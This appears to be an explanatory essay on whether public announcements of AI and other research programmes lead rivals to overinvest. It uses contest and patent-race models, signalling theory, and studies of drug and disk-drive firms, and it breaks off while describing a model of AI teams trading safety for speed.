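# Do rival AI programme announcements lead competitors to overinvest in research?

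## What the claim says and what would show it

A programme announcement is a public statement that a government or company will pursue some research goal, usually with a sum of money, a date or both. It often comes long before there are any results. One common claim is that competitors who learn of such a plan fear falling behind and put more into their own research than is good for them. People have argued over versions of this claim for missiles, spacecraft and computers, and more recently for artificial intelligence.

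In January 2025, for example, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan for $500 billion of AI infrastructure in the United States. Within days, *The Empire Strikes Back* (2025), from the hardware news site TechPowerUp, reported that China was preparing a plan of one trillion yuan (about $138 billion) for data centres and AI chips, and described it as a rival to Stargate. NIICE's *Star Wars Syndrome* likens Stargate to the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's 1983 plan for a space-based missile shield.

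Anyone already inclined to the claim can read this sequence as a confirmation, but two plans in one week are a long way from overinvestment. Getting there takes three premises:

1. The rival notices the announcement and believes it.
2. The rival then spends more than it would have spent had nobody made the announcement (its counterfactual spending).
3. The increase is larger than was worth making.

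Each part of the claim can fail while the others hold. Chinese planners might not have believed the Stargate announcement. They might have believed it but spent only what they had already planned to spend. Or they might have spent more because of it, and the increase might have been justified.

Missy Cummings, an engineering professor, made this argument about AI most directly, in an essay for Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues' *Policy Roundtable*. She argued that a country might gain merely by acting as if it had advanced AI, because others could then spend heavily trying to match capabilities that may be unachievable. During the Cold War, anyone could watch a rival's ships come into port, but software can't be observed in this way, and people behind the scenes may be doing the work in an impressive demonstration. Her evidence came from driverless cars, where she blamed inflated claims for a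 first-to-market race that had already cost more than $100 billion. This makes the mechanism believable in one industry, but it doesn't show how much of the spending was a response to competitors' claims and how much came from each company's own hopes for the product.

An announcement may also be aimed at the announcer's own funders rather than at rivals, which makes it harder for rivals to know whether to believe it. Lin (2026), in *On Optimism About New Military Technologies*, traces part of the American military's optimism to programme managers who misrepresent their prospects to win resources. A foreign government that takes such a plan at face value is relying on a pitch for domestic funding.

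### Announcements, results, money and secrets

Cummings wrote mostly about faked capabilities rather than programmes. A demonstrated capability, real or faked, gives rivals evidence that something can be done, whereas a programme announcement gives them evidence only that somebody intends to try. Much of the recent history of AI policy has been a response to demonstrated capabilities. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, key members of the US administration became increasingly concerned with artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work) after the release of ChatGPT. They were reacting to a product that anyone could try, so it would be a mistake to count what they did next as a response to a programme announcement.

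The money announced for a programme can also differ from the money committed to it. In February 2025 the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen, launched InvestAI, which aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion from European programmes, national budgets and private capital, according to Dagens' *EU goes all in on €200 billion AI drive*. The plan included a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories", very large data centres for AI. When the Commission invited bids for seven of them in July 2026, it offered €10 billion of public money and hoped for another €20 billion from private investors, according to *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). A competitor that matched the €200 billion figure in 2025 would therefore have been matching a target rather than committed money.

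Competitors may also respond to what they learn, or fear, about each other's secret work. The American atomic bomb is the precedent people cite most readily, but the scientists who pressed for it feared a German bomb project that Germany had never announced, so they were not responding to an announcement. Something similar holds for AI companies. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a model of competition between AI firms, assumes that a firm's internal capabilities become observable only after a lag, once the firm deploys them. During that lag, its rivals have to rely on public statements, leaks and guesswork, and it will often be hard to tell afterwards which of these influenced them.

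### Three meanings of "too much"

The simplest benchmark for overinvestment is the spender's own aims. By this measure, a party overinvests when it spends more than would have served those aims, given what it could have known at the time. *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) quotes a similar idea from the political scientist Charles Glaser, "suboptimal arming", in which a state launches a buildup "poorly matched to its security environment".

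Another benchmark is the rivals' joint interest. Rivals jointly overinvest when each one's spending makes sense for it individually but all of them end up worse off than if all had spent less. This can happen without any of them making a mistake. The last benchmark is society's interest, which covers everyone the research helps or harms, not only the rivals.

In a simple example, two rivals compete for a prize worth 100, and each one's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each rival's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, minus its own spending. *The incidence of overdissipation in rent seeking contests* analyses payoffs of this kind.

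| A spends | B spends | A nets | B nets | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 40 | 40 | 80 |
| 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 50 |
| about 46 | 25 | about 19 | about 10 | about 29 |

If two rivals each spend 10 competing for a prize worth 100, each has an even chance of winning and expects to net 40. If both spend 25, their chances are still even, so the extra 30 is wasted. But when both spend 10, either could do better by raising its own spending to about 22 while the other's stayed the same. When both spend 25, neither gains by changing its spending alone. The rivals can therefore waste money as a pair even though each acts sensibly.

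In the last row, A wrongly thinks the prize is worth 200, perhaps because B's announcement talked it up. Given that belief, A's best answer to B's 25 is to spend about 46. A now wins nearly two times in three but nets about 19 when it could have had 25, so it has overspent even by its own measure. A loses about 6 from its mistake, while B loses about 15 because its chance of winning has shrunk. People who describe a grand announcement as a trap for the other side tend to overlook that, when both sides want the same prize, luring a rival into spending more hurts the announcer unless it gains in some other way from the rival's exhaustion.

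The race may leave society better or worse off. Going from 10 to 25 each costs the two rivals 30 in total. If outsiders can use the resulting discoveries without paying for them (a spillover) and gain more than 30, society benefits even though both rivals end up worse off. If the research endangers bystanders, even 10 each may be too much. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) separates such influences by dividing the pressure on AI developers to race into three parts: discounting, the hazard that each developer imposes on others, and the contest for the prize. Only the contest part corresponds to the waste in the table.

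Much of the commentary on AI spending uses "overinvestment" in the joint sense without saying so. Mint's *AI boom*, an opinion piece, argues that the race to build AI infrastructure will probably lead to overinvestment because the race is mostly winner-take-all, with many entrants and room for perhaps two or three successes. This argument is about contests and could be true of companies that never announced anything, so the role of announcements needs separate evidence.

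In a public exchange in January 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, was asked whether he would support a pause if he could be sure that all his competitors would join. He answered "I think so", and Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, agreed. This is some direct evidence that rivals see a joint interest in restraint. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange in *Racing to Ruin* and model two firms advancing a technology that carries a shared risk of disaster. When the risk is low relative to the profit from going further, each firm continues whatever the other does. When the risk is high, each prefers to stop, but only if the other stops too. However, the executives were talking about the pace of development, and a company could slow its most dangerous research while buying as many chips as before.

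### Judging beforehand and afterwards

A programme's failure does not show that a rival's announcement led the spender to waste money, because a good investment can still fail. A project that costs 10 and has a one in five chance of yielding something worth 100 returns 20 on average, so a sensible government would start it even though it would fail four times in five. Conversely, a project that costs 60 and has an even chance of yielding 100 returns only 50 on average, so it is a poor investment even if it succeeds.

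Whether a spender overinvested depends on what it could have known when it decided. The atomic bomb shows how much this standard can change the verdict. Hitler decided against a crash programme in June 1942, so the fear of a German bomb that drove many of the American project's scientists was mistaken. The Bulletin's article nevertheless judges that they were "surely right" to press ahead in 1942, given how little they knew. It also argues that better intelligence could have reduced the need for the project, which took 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. I think these two judgments are compatible if "could have known" covers only facts a government could have obtained with reasonable effort.

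During the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, leading American experts believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in intercontinental missiles and urged a rapid buildup. A 1961 intelligence estimate then counted four Soviet missiles against about forty American ones. The Army and the Navy had doubted the gap, but officials had sidelined their dissent. This is harder to excuse than a wrong guess in wartime, and much closer to overinvestment by the government's own standards, because the government already had the right answer and ignored it. Even so, the false alarm shows only that the stated reason for hurrying was wrong, not how many missiles the United States would have wanted without it.

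### Showing that the announcement did it

Even if a rival's spending rose after an announcement, the plans behind it may be older than the announcement. As Horowitz and colleagues noted, China's government had declared its intention to lead the world in AI by 2030 well before Stargate. A trillion-yuan plan that surfaces within days of a foreign announcement was very probably already in preparation, so the speed that makes the headline persuasive counts against the causal story. Timing is better evidence when a project is missing from a rival's earlier plans and appears after enough time for someone to have designed it.

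A common cause may also have led both sides to spend more. The Straits Times' *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising* (2026) reports that Alphabet, Google's parent, had capital expenditure of $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and that big technology firms say they must keep buying computing capacity to stay competitive. (Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly data centres and chips, and only part of it serves research.) The firms' explanation suggests a race, but revenue at Google's cloud business doubled over the same period, and customer demand for computing beyond what the industry can supply would push Alphabet and its competitors to build at the same time even if none of them had announced a research programme.

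The obvious test is to compare budgets before and after the announcement, but this requires care for two reasons. First, officials can relabel old money as a response. InvestAI's €200 billion draws partly on European programmes and national contributions, so it cannot count as new spending until the money already in those budgets is subtracted. Second, the figures compared must cover the same kind of spending. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns that venture capital, corporate capital expenditure and public research funding are separate statistical categories, and that mixing them can exaggerate how exceptional AI investment is.

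Some pledges never turn into spending. In December 2026, President Macron of France and Rob Jetten, the Dutch prime minister, presented AI projects by eight large European companies, and Macron spoke of a race with the United States and China that Europe wanted to win, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). UNN's *Europe no longer wants to depend on the US and China* (2026) reports that he also said the projects, which were announced in response to others, did not yet have timelines or budgets.

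Internal documents can help show motive, which budgets cannot. Minutes in which officials weigh a rival's plan before settling their own budget are much stronger evidence than a speech that cites the rival afterwards, because people who want money have reason to invoke a competitor whether or not they believe in it. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage contending that the US–China AI race began as a fiction, and that many of its prominent promoters stand to benefit from it through investments and permissive regulation. If that is even partly right, some spending that looks like alarm would be spending that its sponsors already wanted and used a rival's programme to justify. Internal documents can mislead in the same way, since the same people write many of them.

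The most informative test is probably to compare actors who responded to an announcement with actors who saw it and did not. The European gigafactory plan allows a rough version of this comparison. By the end of July 2026, 18 of the 27 EU governments had pledged about €3 billion between them and nine had pledged nothing, as Antena 3 reported in *UE este gata să investească miliarde de euro pentru gigafabrici AI*. All 27 had heard the same news from Washington and Beijing. But the governments that pledged nothing cited pressure on their budgets, and the Dutch government had written in March that its current budget left no room for the commitment. We can therefore infer little from their restraint about whether they believed the American and Chinese plans. A better comparison would use a government or company that took the announcement seriously and could have afforded to respond, but kept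 to its existing plans.

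## Why rivals in a research race can spend too much

The example of two rivals who each spend 25 on a prize worth 100 comes from a contest model that the economist Gordon Tullock published in 1980. Economists apply it to lawsuits, lobbying and sport as well as research, because it fits any competition in which spending more improves a side's chances without guaranteeing a win. They can also use it to calculate exactly how much a sensible rival should spend once it learns that the other side will spend more, which is central to the overinvestment claim. That amount is often less than the rival would have spent before.

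### The best reply to a larger budget

Suppose that A spends x, B spends y, and the prize is worth V to each of them. A wins with probability x/(x + y), so its expected payoff is

V·x/(x + y) − x

An extra unit of spending costs A one unit and adds V·y/(x + y)² to its expected winnings. A should therefore keep adding money until that gain has fallen to 1, which happens when (x + y)² = V·y. Solving for x gives A's best reply to whatever B spends:

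x = √(V·y) − y

Once B spends as much as the prize is worth, the best reply is zero and A should stay out.

The rivals are in equilibrium when each one's spending is the best reply to the other's. Two equal rivals will spend the same amount, so y = x, which gives 2x = √(V·x) and hence x = V/4. With a prize of 100, each spends 25, as in the earlier example, and together they spend half the value of the prize. With more rivals the share is larger. Five equal rivals would spend 16 each, or 80 in total. The share is also larger when the bigger spender is more likely to win. If the bigger spender always won, two equal rivals would on average spend the whole value of the prize between them.

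All of this is joint overinvestment, and it happens without any announcement. Now suppose B announces that it will spend more than 25, and A believes it. The table shows A's best reply if A still thinks the prize is worth 100, and if A concludes from the announcement that it must be worth 200.

| B will spend | A's best reply, prize worth 100 | A's best reply, prize worth 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | about 46 |
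| 36 | 24 | about 49 |
| 64 | 16 | about 49 |
| 100 | 0 | about 41 |

*Strategically equivalent contests* describes A's best reply to B's spending as an inverted U: A's spending rises with B's while B is the smaller spender, peaks when the two are equal, and then falls. With the prize fixed at 100, if B had been spending 4, A's best reply would have been 16, and an announcement that took B up to 25 would take A up to 25 as well. If B's spending grew further, A would cut its own, because each unit it added would do less to improve its chance of winning. The usual story, in which a larger foreign programme leads to a larger one at home, therefore holds when B had been spending very little, but not when B already spends 25 or more.

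The second column of replies shows that A's view of the prize matters much more than B's budget. If B spends 36, A will spend more than 25 once it values the prize at a little over 103. If B spends 100, A would have to value the prize at more than 156 to do the same. So when B's programme is moderate, a slight increase in the perceived value of winning outweighs the discouraging effect of B's spending.

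As in the earlier example, A overspends if a competitor's announcement leads it to overestimate the prize. But if the prize really is worth 200, spending 49 is the right reply to the rival's 36, and staying at 24 would cost A about 10. In that case, the announcement may have corrected an estimate that was too low.

The exact figures depend on Tullock's formula, in which a side's chances depend on the ratio of the two budgets. Hirshleifer pointed out in 1989 that this formula represents only one of two standard families of contest. In the other, the chances depend on the difference between the two efforts, so a side that spends nothing may still win. It is hard to know which family better fits a given research programme, so the numbers in the table are best read as showing the direction of effects rather than their size.

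### Favourites and underdogs

Avinash Dixit's 1987 paper on strategic behaviour in contests examined a contestant that can commit to a budget before the other side chooses. A government does something similar when it announces a programme and writes the funding into law. Dixit found that the effect depends on which side is the favourite, meaning the one with a better than even chance if both chose at the same time. Equal rivals have almost nothing to gain from a small commitment, because the best-reply curve is flat at the budgets they would choose simultaneously (in the table, B's increase from 25 to 36 changed A's best reply by only 1). When the rivals are unequal, their curves slope in opposite directions.

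Suppose B's laboratories are four times as productive as A's, so each unit B spends counts as four. With a prize of 100, both sides spend 16 in equilibrium and B wins four times in five. If B instead announces a binding commitment to spend 25, A's best reply is to spend nothing. B then nets 75 instead of 64, and total spending falls from 32 to 25.

If A, the underdog, commits itself to 25 instead, B's best reply is to increase from 16 to about 19. This is the response that the overinvestment claim describes, but it is small, and the announcement hurts A itself. A's expected payoff drops from 4 to zero, while B's drops from 64 to about 56. A would have done better to commit itself to about 6, which would have led B to cut back to about 11.

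In this model, an announcement draws out more spending when the weaker side makes it, but the weaker side has no reason to make it if it only wants the prize. It might have another reason, such as making B poorer. However, A's 9 extra units of spending reduce B's expected payoff by only about 8, so the announcement works poorly even as a cost-imposing strategy (acting so that a rival's response costs it more than it costs you). B has not made a mistake either, since 19 is the right budget given what A is spending.

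### Patent races

The contest model leaves out timing. In the late 1970s economists began to model research as a race in which the first firm to make a discovery gets a patent and the others get nothing. In Glenn Loury's 1979 version, each firm pays for its research at the outset. The more it spends, the sooner it can expect to succeed, although the actual date is random. If doubling the budget doubles a firm's speed and firms do not discount the future, Loury's race is mathematically the same as Tullock's contest, and firms respond to a larger rival in the same way.

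In 1980, Tom Lee and Louis Wilde changed one assumption and got the opposite result. In their model, a firm pays for its research year by year and stops when somebody wins. A faster rival makes the race shorter, so each firm expects to pay for less time, which makes spending more per year more attractive.

A numerical example shows the size of the difference. The prize is again 100. A laboratory that spends 1 a year would need ten years on average to make the discovery, and quadrupling its budget doubles its speed. In equilibrium, two such laboratories spend about 11 a year each. If B now quadruples its budget, A's best reply is to raise its own to about 15 a year. But the race will then last about eleven months on average instead of eighteen, so A's expected total spending falls from about 17 to about 14. This matters for the historical cases because the evidence there usually consists of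 annual budgets, which would show an escalation even when a laboratory expects to spend less on the whole project.

The patent-race models also explain more clearly why firms can do too much research from society's point of view. Loury found that, for a given number of firms, each invests more than is socially best because it ignores how its own effort reduces the others' chances. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz, also writing in 1980, showed that an industry could spend too much on research and get too little out of it because firms duplicate each other's work.

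Rivals can spend too much because the winner collects the whole prize even if it has brought the discovery forward only a little. Suppose one laboratory expects to finish in three years, and a second of the same quality joins, cutting the expected wait to eighteen months. If each year's earlier arrival is worth 10 to society, the newcomer contributes 15, but it has an even chance of a prize worth 100, so it would be willing to pay up to 50 to take part. If a year's earlier arrival were worth 40 instead, the newcomer would contribute 60 but still be willing to pay no more than 50, so there could be too little research. Rivals in a race do more research than a single firm would, and whether they do too much depends on how much the public gains from an earlier discovery.

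Competition can delay research when firms can postpone a project and its payoff is uncertain. Two rivals may both wait longer than a single firm would, because each knows that starting could prompt the other to start too.

### Falling behind

No firm is ever ahead in Loury's model of a research race or in Lee and Wilde's. Doraszelski (2003), in *An R&D race with knowledge accumulation*, traces this to their assumption that the chance of success at any moment depends only on current spending, so a firm that has worked for five years is no closer to success than one that has just started. These "memoryless" models are therefore a poor guide to what happens when a rival with years of work behind it makes an announcement.

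Drew Fudenberg, Richard Gilbert, Joseph Stiglitz and Jean Tirole (1983) and Christopher Harris and John Vickers (1985) divided the research into steps, so that a firm's earlier progress counts. In a simple example, each step costs 20, both firms can take one step a month, and the prize is worth 100. The leader has three steps to go and the follower four. The leader will certainly finish, because it only has to spend another 60 to win 100. The follower knows this and knows it can't catch up, so it drops out immediately to avoid wasting more money. In such models, a firm that gets even slightly ahead can pre-empt its rival, and it no longer has to hurry once the rival has gone.

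This result is extreme because progress in these models involves no luck. Harris and Vickers made progress uncertain in their 1987 model, where the follower stays in the race but spends less than the leader, so the gap tends to widen. Economists call this the discouragement effect. As a result, most of the spending comes while the rivals are level.

A follower keeps competing if it has a way to overtake the leader. Fudenberg et al. (1983) showed that this leapfrogging is possible when the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay, or when a single breakthrough can put the follower ahead. Fudenberg and Koh, who model a race with a shared risk of disaster, classify these as models in which firms observe their rivals' progress and respond to it. A government that has only heard of a ten-year plan abroad may not be able to tell whether it is ahead or how far behind it is, and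 that uncertainty would give it less reason to give up.

Discouragement has other limits. Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, notes that a head start lets a firm pre-empt others if it gives a distinct advantage in securing an exclusive right to the innovation. Otherwise, several firms can do the research at the same time, each with a reasonable expectation of a return. Finance can also favour the leader. *Cash breeds Success* models patent races in which firms raise money from investors who cannot check how hard they work, and applies the model to American pharmaceutical patents from 1975 to 1999. In the model's equilibrium, a firm is more likely to win the more cash it holds before the race and the less its rivals hold. A rival with cash is therefore more discouraging than one with the same plan and no cash, which is another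 reason to distinguish announced sums from committed ones.

Doraszelski doubted that followers usually give up. One of his examples closely resembles a programme announcement. In 1998 a private company, Celera Genomics, challenged the publicly funded Human Genome Project to be the first to sequence the human genome. The public project announced that it would move its target date from 2005 to 2003, and it sharply increased its pace during 1999. Celera started as the underdog but completed a draft first, in 2000. His other example involves a product. In 2000 the chip company Transmeta unveiled a low-power processor compatible with Intel's. Intel responded by promising a version of its Pentium III that would match the Transmeta chip's power consumption by the first half of 2001, with further technologies to follow.

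The public project had a large lead when Celera appeared, so its response looks like that of Dixit's favourite, who spends more when the underdog does. The project was fairly clearly responding to Celera, because it had already published a completion date and brought it forward by two years after the challenge. This doesn't show that the acceleration was wasteful, since people who wanted the genome got it earlier. Doraszelski introduces both examples as "casual observation".

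To explain such cases he built a race in which past research counts. A firm's chance of success at any moment depends on its current effort and on its stock of accumulated knowledge:

h = λ·u + γ·z^ψ

Here h is the rate at which the firm makes the discovery, u is its current effort and z is its stock of knowledge. λ and γ measure how much effort and knowledge each contribute to that rate, and ψ determines whether additional knowledge becomes more or less useful as the stock grows. When γ is zero, knowledge has no effect and the model reduces to the memoryless race. The equilibrium has no exact formula, so Doraszelski computed it numerically.

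A firm with a large stock of knowledge may win even if it does little today, so it tends to ease off. The follower lacks this advantage and eventually works harder than the leader, although it may work less hard early on if knowledge has increasing returns. Doraszelski also found that when a rival's knowledge increases, a firm works harder if its own stock is large enough and less hard if it is not. The same news of a foreign rival's progress could therefore lead an experienced laboratory to speed up and a new one to cut back.

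### Research that helps competitors

A rival's research also helps a firm, because firms learn from each other's patents, publications and former employees. People outside the race benefit too. Gilbert notes that most studies find research returns more to society than to the firm that pays for it. A firm that keeps only part of the benefit has too little reason to invest, which counteracts the pressure from racing to spend too much.

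Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying Technology Spillovers and Product Market Rivalry*, tried to measure both forces in data that followed American firms over time. Firms that work on similar technologies are often competitors too, so one firm's research can both help and hurt another. The study separates the two effects by measuring how close firms are in the technologies they work on and, separately, in the markets where they sell. A firm gains from the discoveries of firms that work on similar technologies but sell in different markets, and mostly loses sales to firms that sell in the same markets but work on different technologies.

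A simple comparison would still be misleading, because a scientific advance can lead neighbouring firms to spend more and do better at the same time. Bloom and his co-authors therefore used changes in federal and state tax incentives for research and development (R&D). A tax credit gives some firms a reason to do more research even when there has been no scientific advance, so any later change in their neighbours' results is more likely to be due to that research.

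One study found that the benefit from shared technology was larger than the harm from rivalry, and the return to society was at least twice the return to the firm. Smaller firms' research benefited others less, because these firms tend to work in technological niches. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2018), in *Have R&D Spillovers Changed?*, extended the study's data by fifteen years, to 2015, and updated its measures of how close firms are. They found that spillovers were about as large as in the mid-1980s, while the ratio of social to private returns had risen from 3 to 4.

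These estimates are the best reason to doubt that research races waste money from society's point of view. If an extra dollar of a firm's research is worth two or three dollars to society, an announcement that scares the firm into spending more may benefit the public. However, the estimates cover ordinary research by American companies. If several rivals start crash programmes in the same year, they may pay more for the same scientists and repeat one another's experiments, and the last dollar they spend could return much less than the average dollar.

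Spillovers do not justify a company's research spending if it exceeds what the company itself stands to gain. A government can defend the same budget more easily, because much of the benefit that spills over to other firms stays inside the country. A minister who funds a laboratory in response to a foreign programme can reasonably count the benefits to domestic firms.

### What drug companies and disk-drive makers did

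Textbooks often introduce patent races with two drug companies pursuing the same molecule, and drug research offers some apparent examples. After Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, other companies developed similar compounds until there were at least twelve oral drugs of the same type. Critics of the industry saw this as duplicated effort. In *Racing to Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) tested whether companies were actually racing.

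*Racing to Invest – Patent Races in Pharmaceutical Research?* (Cockburn, 1999) tests whether drug companies race each other, using about twenty years of confidential records from five large American and five large European companies. Together the ten accounted for around a quarter of the world's pharmaceutical research. The records showed spending on narrowly defined programmes, such as one class of antidepressants, so the test could check whether a company spent more on a programme when its competitors did. The paper compares a research race to the Klondike gold rush. If the companies were racing, a promising discovery should draw them all to the same programme, as news of gold drew prospectors, and the more one company found, the less there would be for the rest.

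New science could make all the companies invest at once without any of them reacting to the others. To allow for this, the researchers identified the hundred most cited life sciences papers each year and treated their publication as the event that could prompt investment. After they accounted for such common shocks, spending was "only weakly correlated" across firms. By far the best predictor of what a company spent on a programme was what it had spent the year before. Sales of drugs in the same class had a small effect. In the later chapter, Cockburn writes in one place that there was no correlation with competitors' spending and in another that it was of the very weakest kind, so "weak" is the safer reading.

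The second half of the test gave stronger evidence against the racing model. A company whose competitors were 10 percent more productive than average was itself about 2 percent more productive. If rivals were using up a limited stock of discoveries, it should have been less productive. The test measured productivity as important patents per dollar of research, counting a patent as important if the company had filed it in at least two of the United States, Europe and Japan. Cockburn and Henderson interpret the result as evidence that companies were learning from each other.

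These results count against the view that competitors' spending automatically drives up a firm's own, but they don't rule out strategic behaviour. As Cockburn points out, a firm that sees a rival with a long head start may give up, and if some firms speed up while others withdraw, the correlation between them could be close to zero. The inverted U in Tullock's contest also implies that the correlation could be close to zero, because equal rivals hardly react to each other. The data also cover only ten companies, and they cover drug discovery rather than later development, where firms may behave differently.

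Cockburn and Henderson say they cannot tell whether there was too much or too little research without a measure of its benefit to society. That benefit is hard to judge for the twelve blood-pressure drugs. Patients react differently to similar drugs, and doctors often try several before finding one that suits, so even a twelfth similar drug may be useful to some patients.

Makers of computer disk drives behaved more like racers. Lerner (1997) chose the industry for *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race* because it seemed a particularly good place to find racing. Firms that trailed the leader innovated more than the leader did, even after he controlled for technological opportunity, lack of finance and the turnover of firms. The pattern was weaker where he expected rivalry to matter less, among firms that built drives for their own computers and at times when many new firms were entering.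 This makes it more believable that the firms were watching each other.

The contrast with drugs is probably due partly to differences in what firms can win. Drug research has many prizes, and the second or third company into a field can still earn a good return. Buyers of disk drives could compare products on capacity and price, so a firm that fell behind had an obvious reason to catch up. But disk drive firms with inferior technology still stayed in business longer than one would expect in a race with a single winner.

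Doraszelski cites Lerner's results, along with earlier studies by Grabowski and Baxter (1973), Scherer (1992) and Khanna (1995), as evidence that followers try to catch up. But followers can innovate more than leaders without being alarmed by them, because a leader that brings out a better product loses part of the profit from its existing one, while a firm with little existing profit to lose keeps the whole gain. In 1962, the economist Kenneth Arrow described this weakness in a monopolist's incentive to innovate. Lerner notes that his findings agree with the work of Jennifer Reinganum, whose patent-race models include the same effect.

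In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Igami (2013) used data on disk-drive manufacturers from 1981 to 1998 to try to separate these motives. He estimated a model in which each firm decides when to adopt a new generation of drives, taking into account what its competitors will do. Established firms had a substantial cost advantage and strong reasons to move first and keep newcomers out, yet they adopted more slowly than newcomers. At least 51 percent of this gap in timing, which might be mistaken for the result of newcomers racing to catch up, came from established firms' wish to protect sales of their existing drives.

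## What an announcement tells a rival, and when it misleads

In Tullock's contest, A's best reply depends on how much B will spend and on how much A thinks the prize is worth. Research adds another unknown, because the goal may be impossible however much anyone spends. If A puts the chance that the goal is achievable at p, then the prize is worth only p·V to it at the outset, and its best reply to B's budget y becomes

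x = √(p·V·y) − y

Suppose that the prize is worth 200 but A sees only an even chance that anyone can win it. A then behaves as if the prize were worth 100, and if B sees things the same way, each spends 25. B then announces that it will spend 36. If this doesn't change A's estimate of the chance that the prize can be won, A cuts its own budget slightly, to 24. If A takes B's confidence as a sign that the goal is more achievable and raises its estimate to three quarters, it will spend about 37. But A could also conclude that a project needing so much money must be harder than it looked. If it lowered its estimate to two fifths, it would spend about 18.

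The same announcement can therefore lead a sensible rival to spend more or less, depending on which belief it changes. Rivals also have more reason to trust the announcer about its own budget, which it usually knows better than they do, than about whether the goal is achievable. It may know no more about that than they do unless it has unpublished results. As evidence of the prize's value, the announcement mostly shows that the announcer wants it, and a rival with different needs may not.

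### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that take no resources to make and don't commit the speaker to anything. How far to believe such a statement depends on how likely the speaker was to make it if it were false. Suppose A thinks there is a 20 percent chance that B has a strong programme, and B then claims to have one, as it always would if the claim were true. If a weak B would always make the claim too, A has learned nothing and should stay at 20 percent. If a weak B would make it only half the time, A's estimate should rise to 33 percent. If B has to back up the claim with a demonstration that a strong programme could always stage but a weak one could stage only one time in ten, the estimate should rise to about 71 percent.

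Cheap talk can be informative when the two sides want some of the same things. In 1982 Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed that the closer a speaker's interests are to the listener's, the more precise the information the speaker can credibly pass on. Two laboratories that both want to avoid repeating an experiment can believe each other about which of them is doing it. Rivals for a single prize share much less of an interest in accurate information. A leader wants the follower to give up, so it has a reason to exaggerate its lead, and a follower that understands this will discount the leader's claims.

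Michael Spence's 1973 model of the job market explains what makes a signal more believable. Employers can learn about people's ability from a degree, even one that taught them nothing useful, if able people find it easier to earn. Similarly, an expensive ceremony is no evidence of a strong research programme if a weak one could afford it just as easily.

In a 1997 paper on foreign policy, James Fearon distinguished two ways for a government to make its statements credible. It can sink costs, for example by building the laboratory before it has to. It can also tie its hands by making it embarrassing to back down later. Money already spent is good evidence about the budget, but much weaker evidence that the research will succeed. A public deadline ties a leader's hands, but a deadline ten years away has less effect because most leaders will have left office by then.

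A bluff works only if the rival thinks such false claims are rare, cannot check the claim before committing its own money, and reacts the way the bluffer wants. A government that exaggerates its lead to make a rival give up will be worse off if the rival speeds up instead. But the bluffer needs the rival to speed up if the aim is to exhaust it, as some American officials later claimed to have done to the Soviet Union with missile defence.

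However, a rival can have good reason to respond to an announcement even if it doubts the claim. Suppose A can buy a defence for 10 that would prevent a loss of 100 if B's claim is true. The defence is worth buying once A thinks the claim has more than a 10 percent chance of being true. If B's announcement moves A from 5 percent to 12 percent, A should buy, even though it still thinks B is probably bluffing. If B was bluffing, A will have spent money on a defence it didn't need, but it won't have overinvested by its own standards, because the decision was reasonable given what it knew.

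### Why firms announce early

One reason to announce a product before it is ready is to stop customers from buying a competitor's. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner analysed this in 1986 for products that become more useful as more people adopt them, such as computer operating systems. Someone about to buy the existing product hears that a better but incompatible one is coming and decides to wait. The existing product therefore gains fewer users, and the new one faces a weaker competitor when it arrives. In their model, this can determine which technology wins. It can also leave users as a group worse off, even when the announcement is true, because the old product is less useful to the people who already own it when fewer others adopt it.

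Software companies have announced many products that arrived late or never, known in the industry as "vaporware". In 2001, Barry Bayus, Sanjay Jain and Ambar Rao asked whether the delays were honest mistakes. They modelled early announcements as a way to discourage competitors from developing similar products, compared the model with data on personal-computer software, and concluded that some firms had announced unrealistic dates on purpose. It's hard to prove intent from a missed deadline, since programming is difficult to schedule. But if the tactic works, competitors do less research than they otherwise would, the opposite of what the overinvestment claim predicts.

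Announcements meant to raise money are more likely to draw competitors in. *The Spillover Effect of Fraudulent Financial Reporting on Peer Firms' Investments* (Beatty, Liao and Yu, 2011) summarises a 1994 model by Frank Gigler in which a firm has private information about demand for its product. The firm wants investors to think that demand is high, so that its shares rise, and competitors to think that demand is low, so that they produce less. Neither group would have any reason to believe what the firm told it in private. A public claim of high demand is more believable because it reaches both groups, so the firm can impress investors only by also encouraging its competitors, which harms the firm.

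This reasoning suggests that foreign governments should discount a defence agency's claims more heavily than a company's. A company that talks up its market to shareholders has to compete with the rivals who respond. A defence agency that exaggerates a project to win money from its own legislature may lose nothing if a foreign government responds, and may even gain, because it can cite the foreign programme to justify its next budget.

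### What rivals know about each other

An honest announcement may also make rivals race harder, if it shows them that they are nearly level. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) examines this with a model of teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability and does not choose a budget, so it can improve its chances only by taking fewer safety precautions. Lost safety corresponds to the wasted money in Tullock's contest, except that a disaster hurts everyone and not just the team that took the risk.

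Each team's capability x is a random number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, and its score is x − s. The team with the highest score wins and builds its AI, which works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's does, and 0 after a disaster. The number e, which Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity, measures how much the teams mind losing to each other. When μ is large, the teams' capabilities tend to be far apart, so lowering s is less likely to change who wins.

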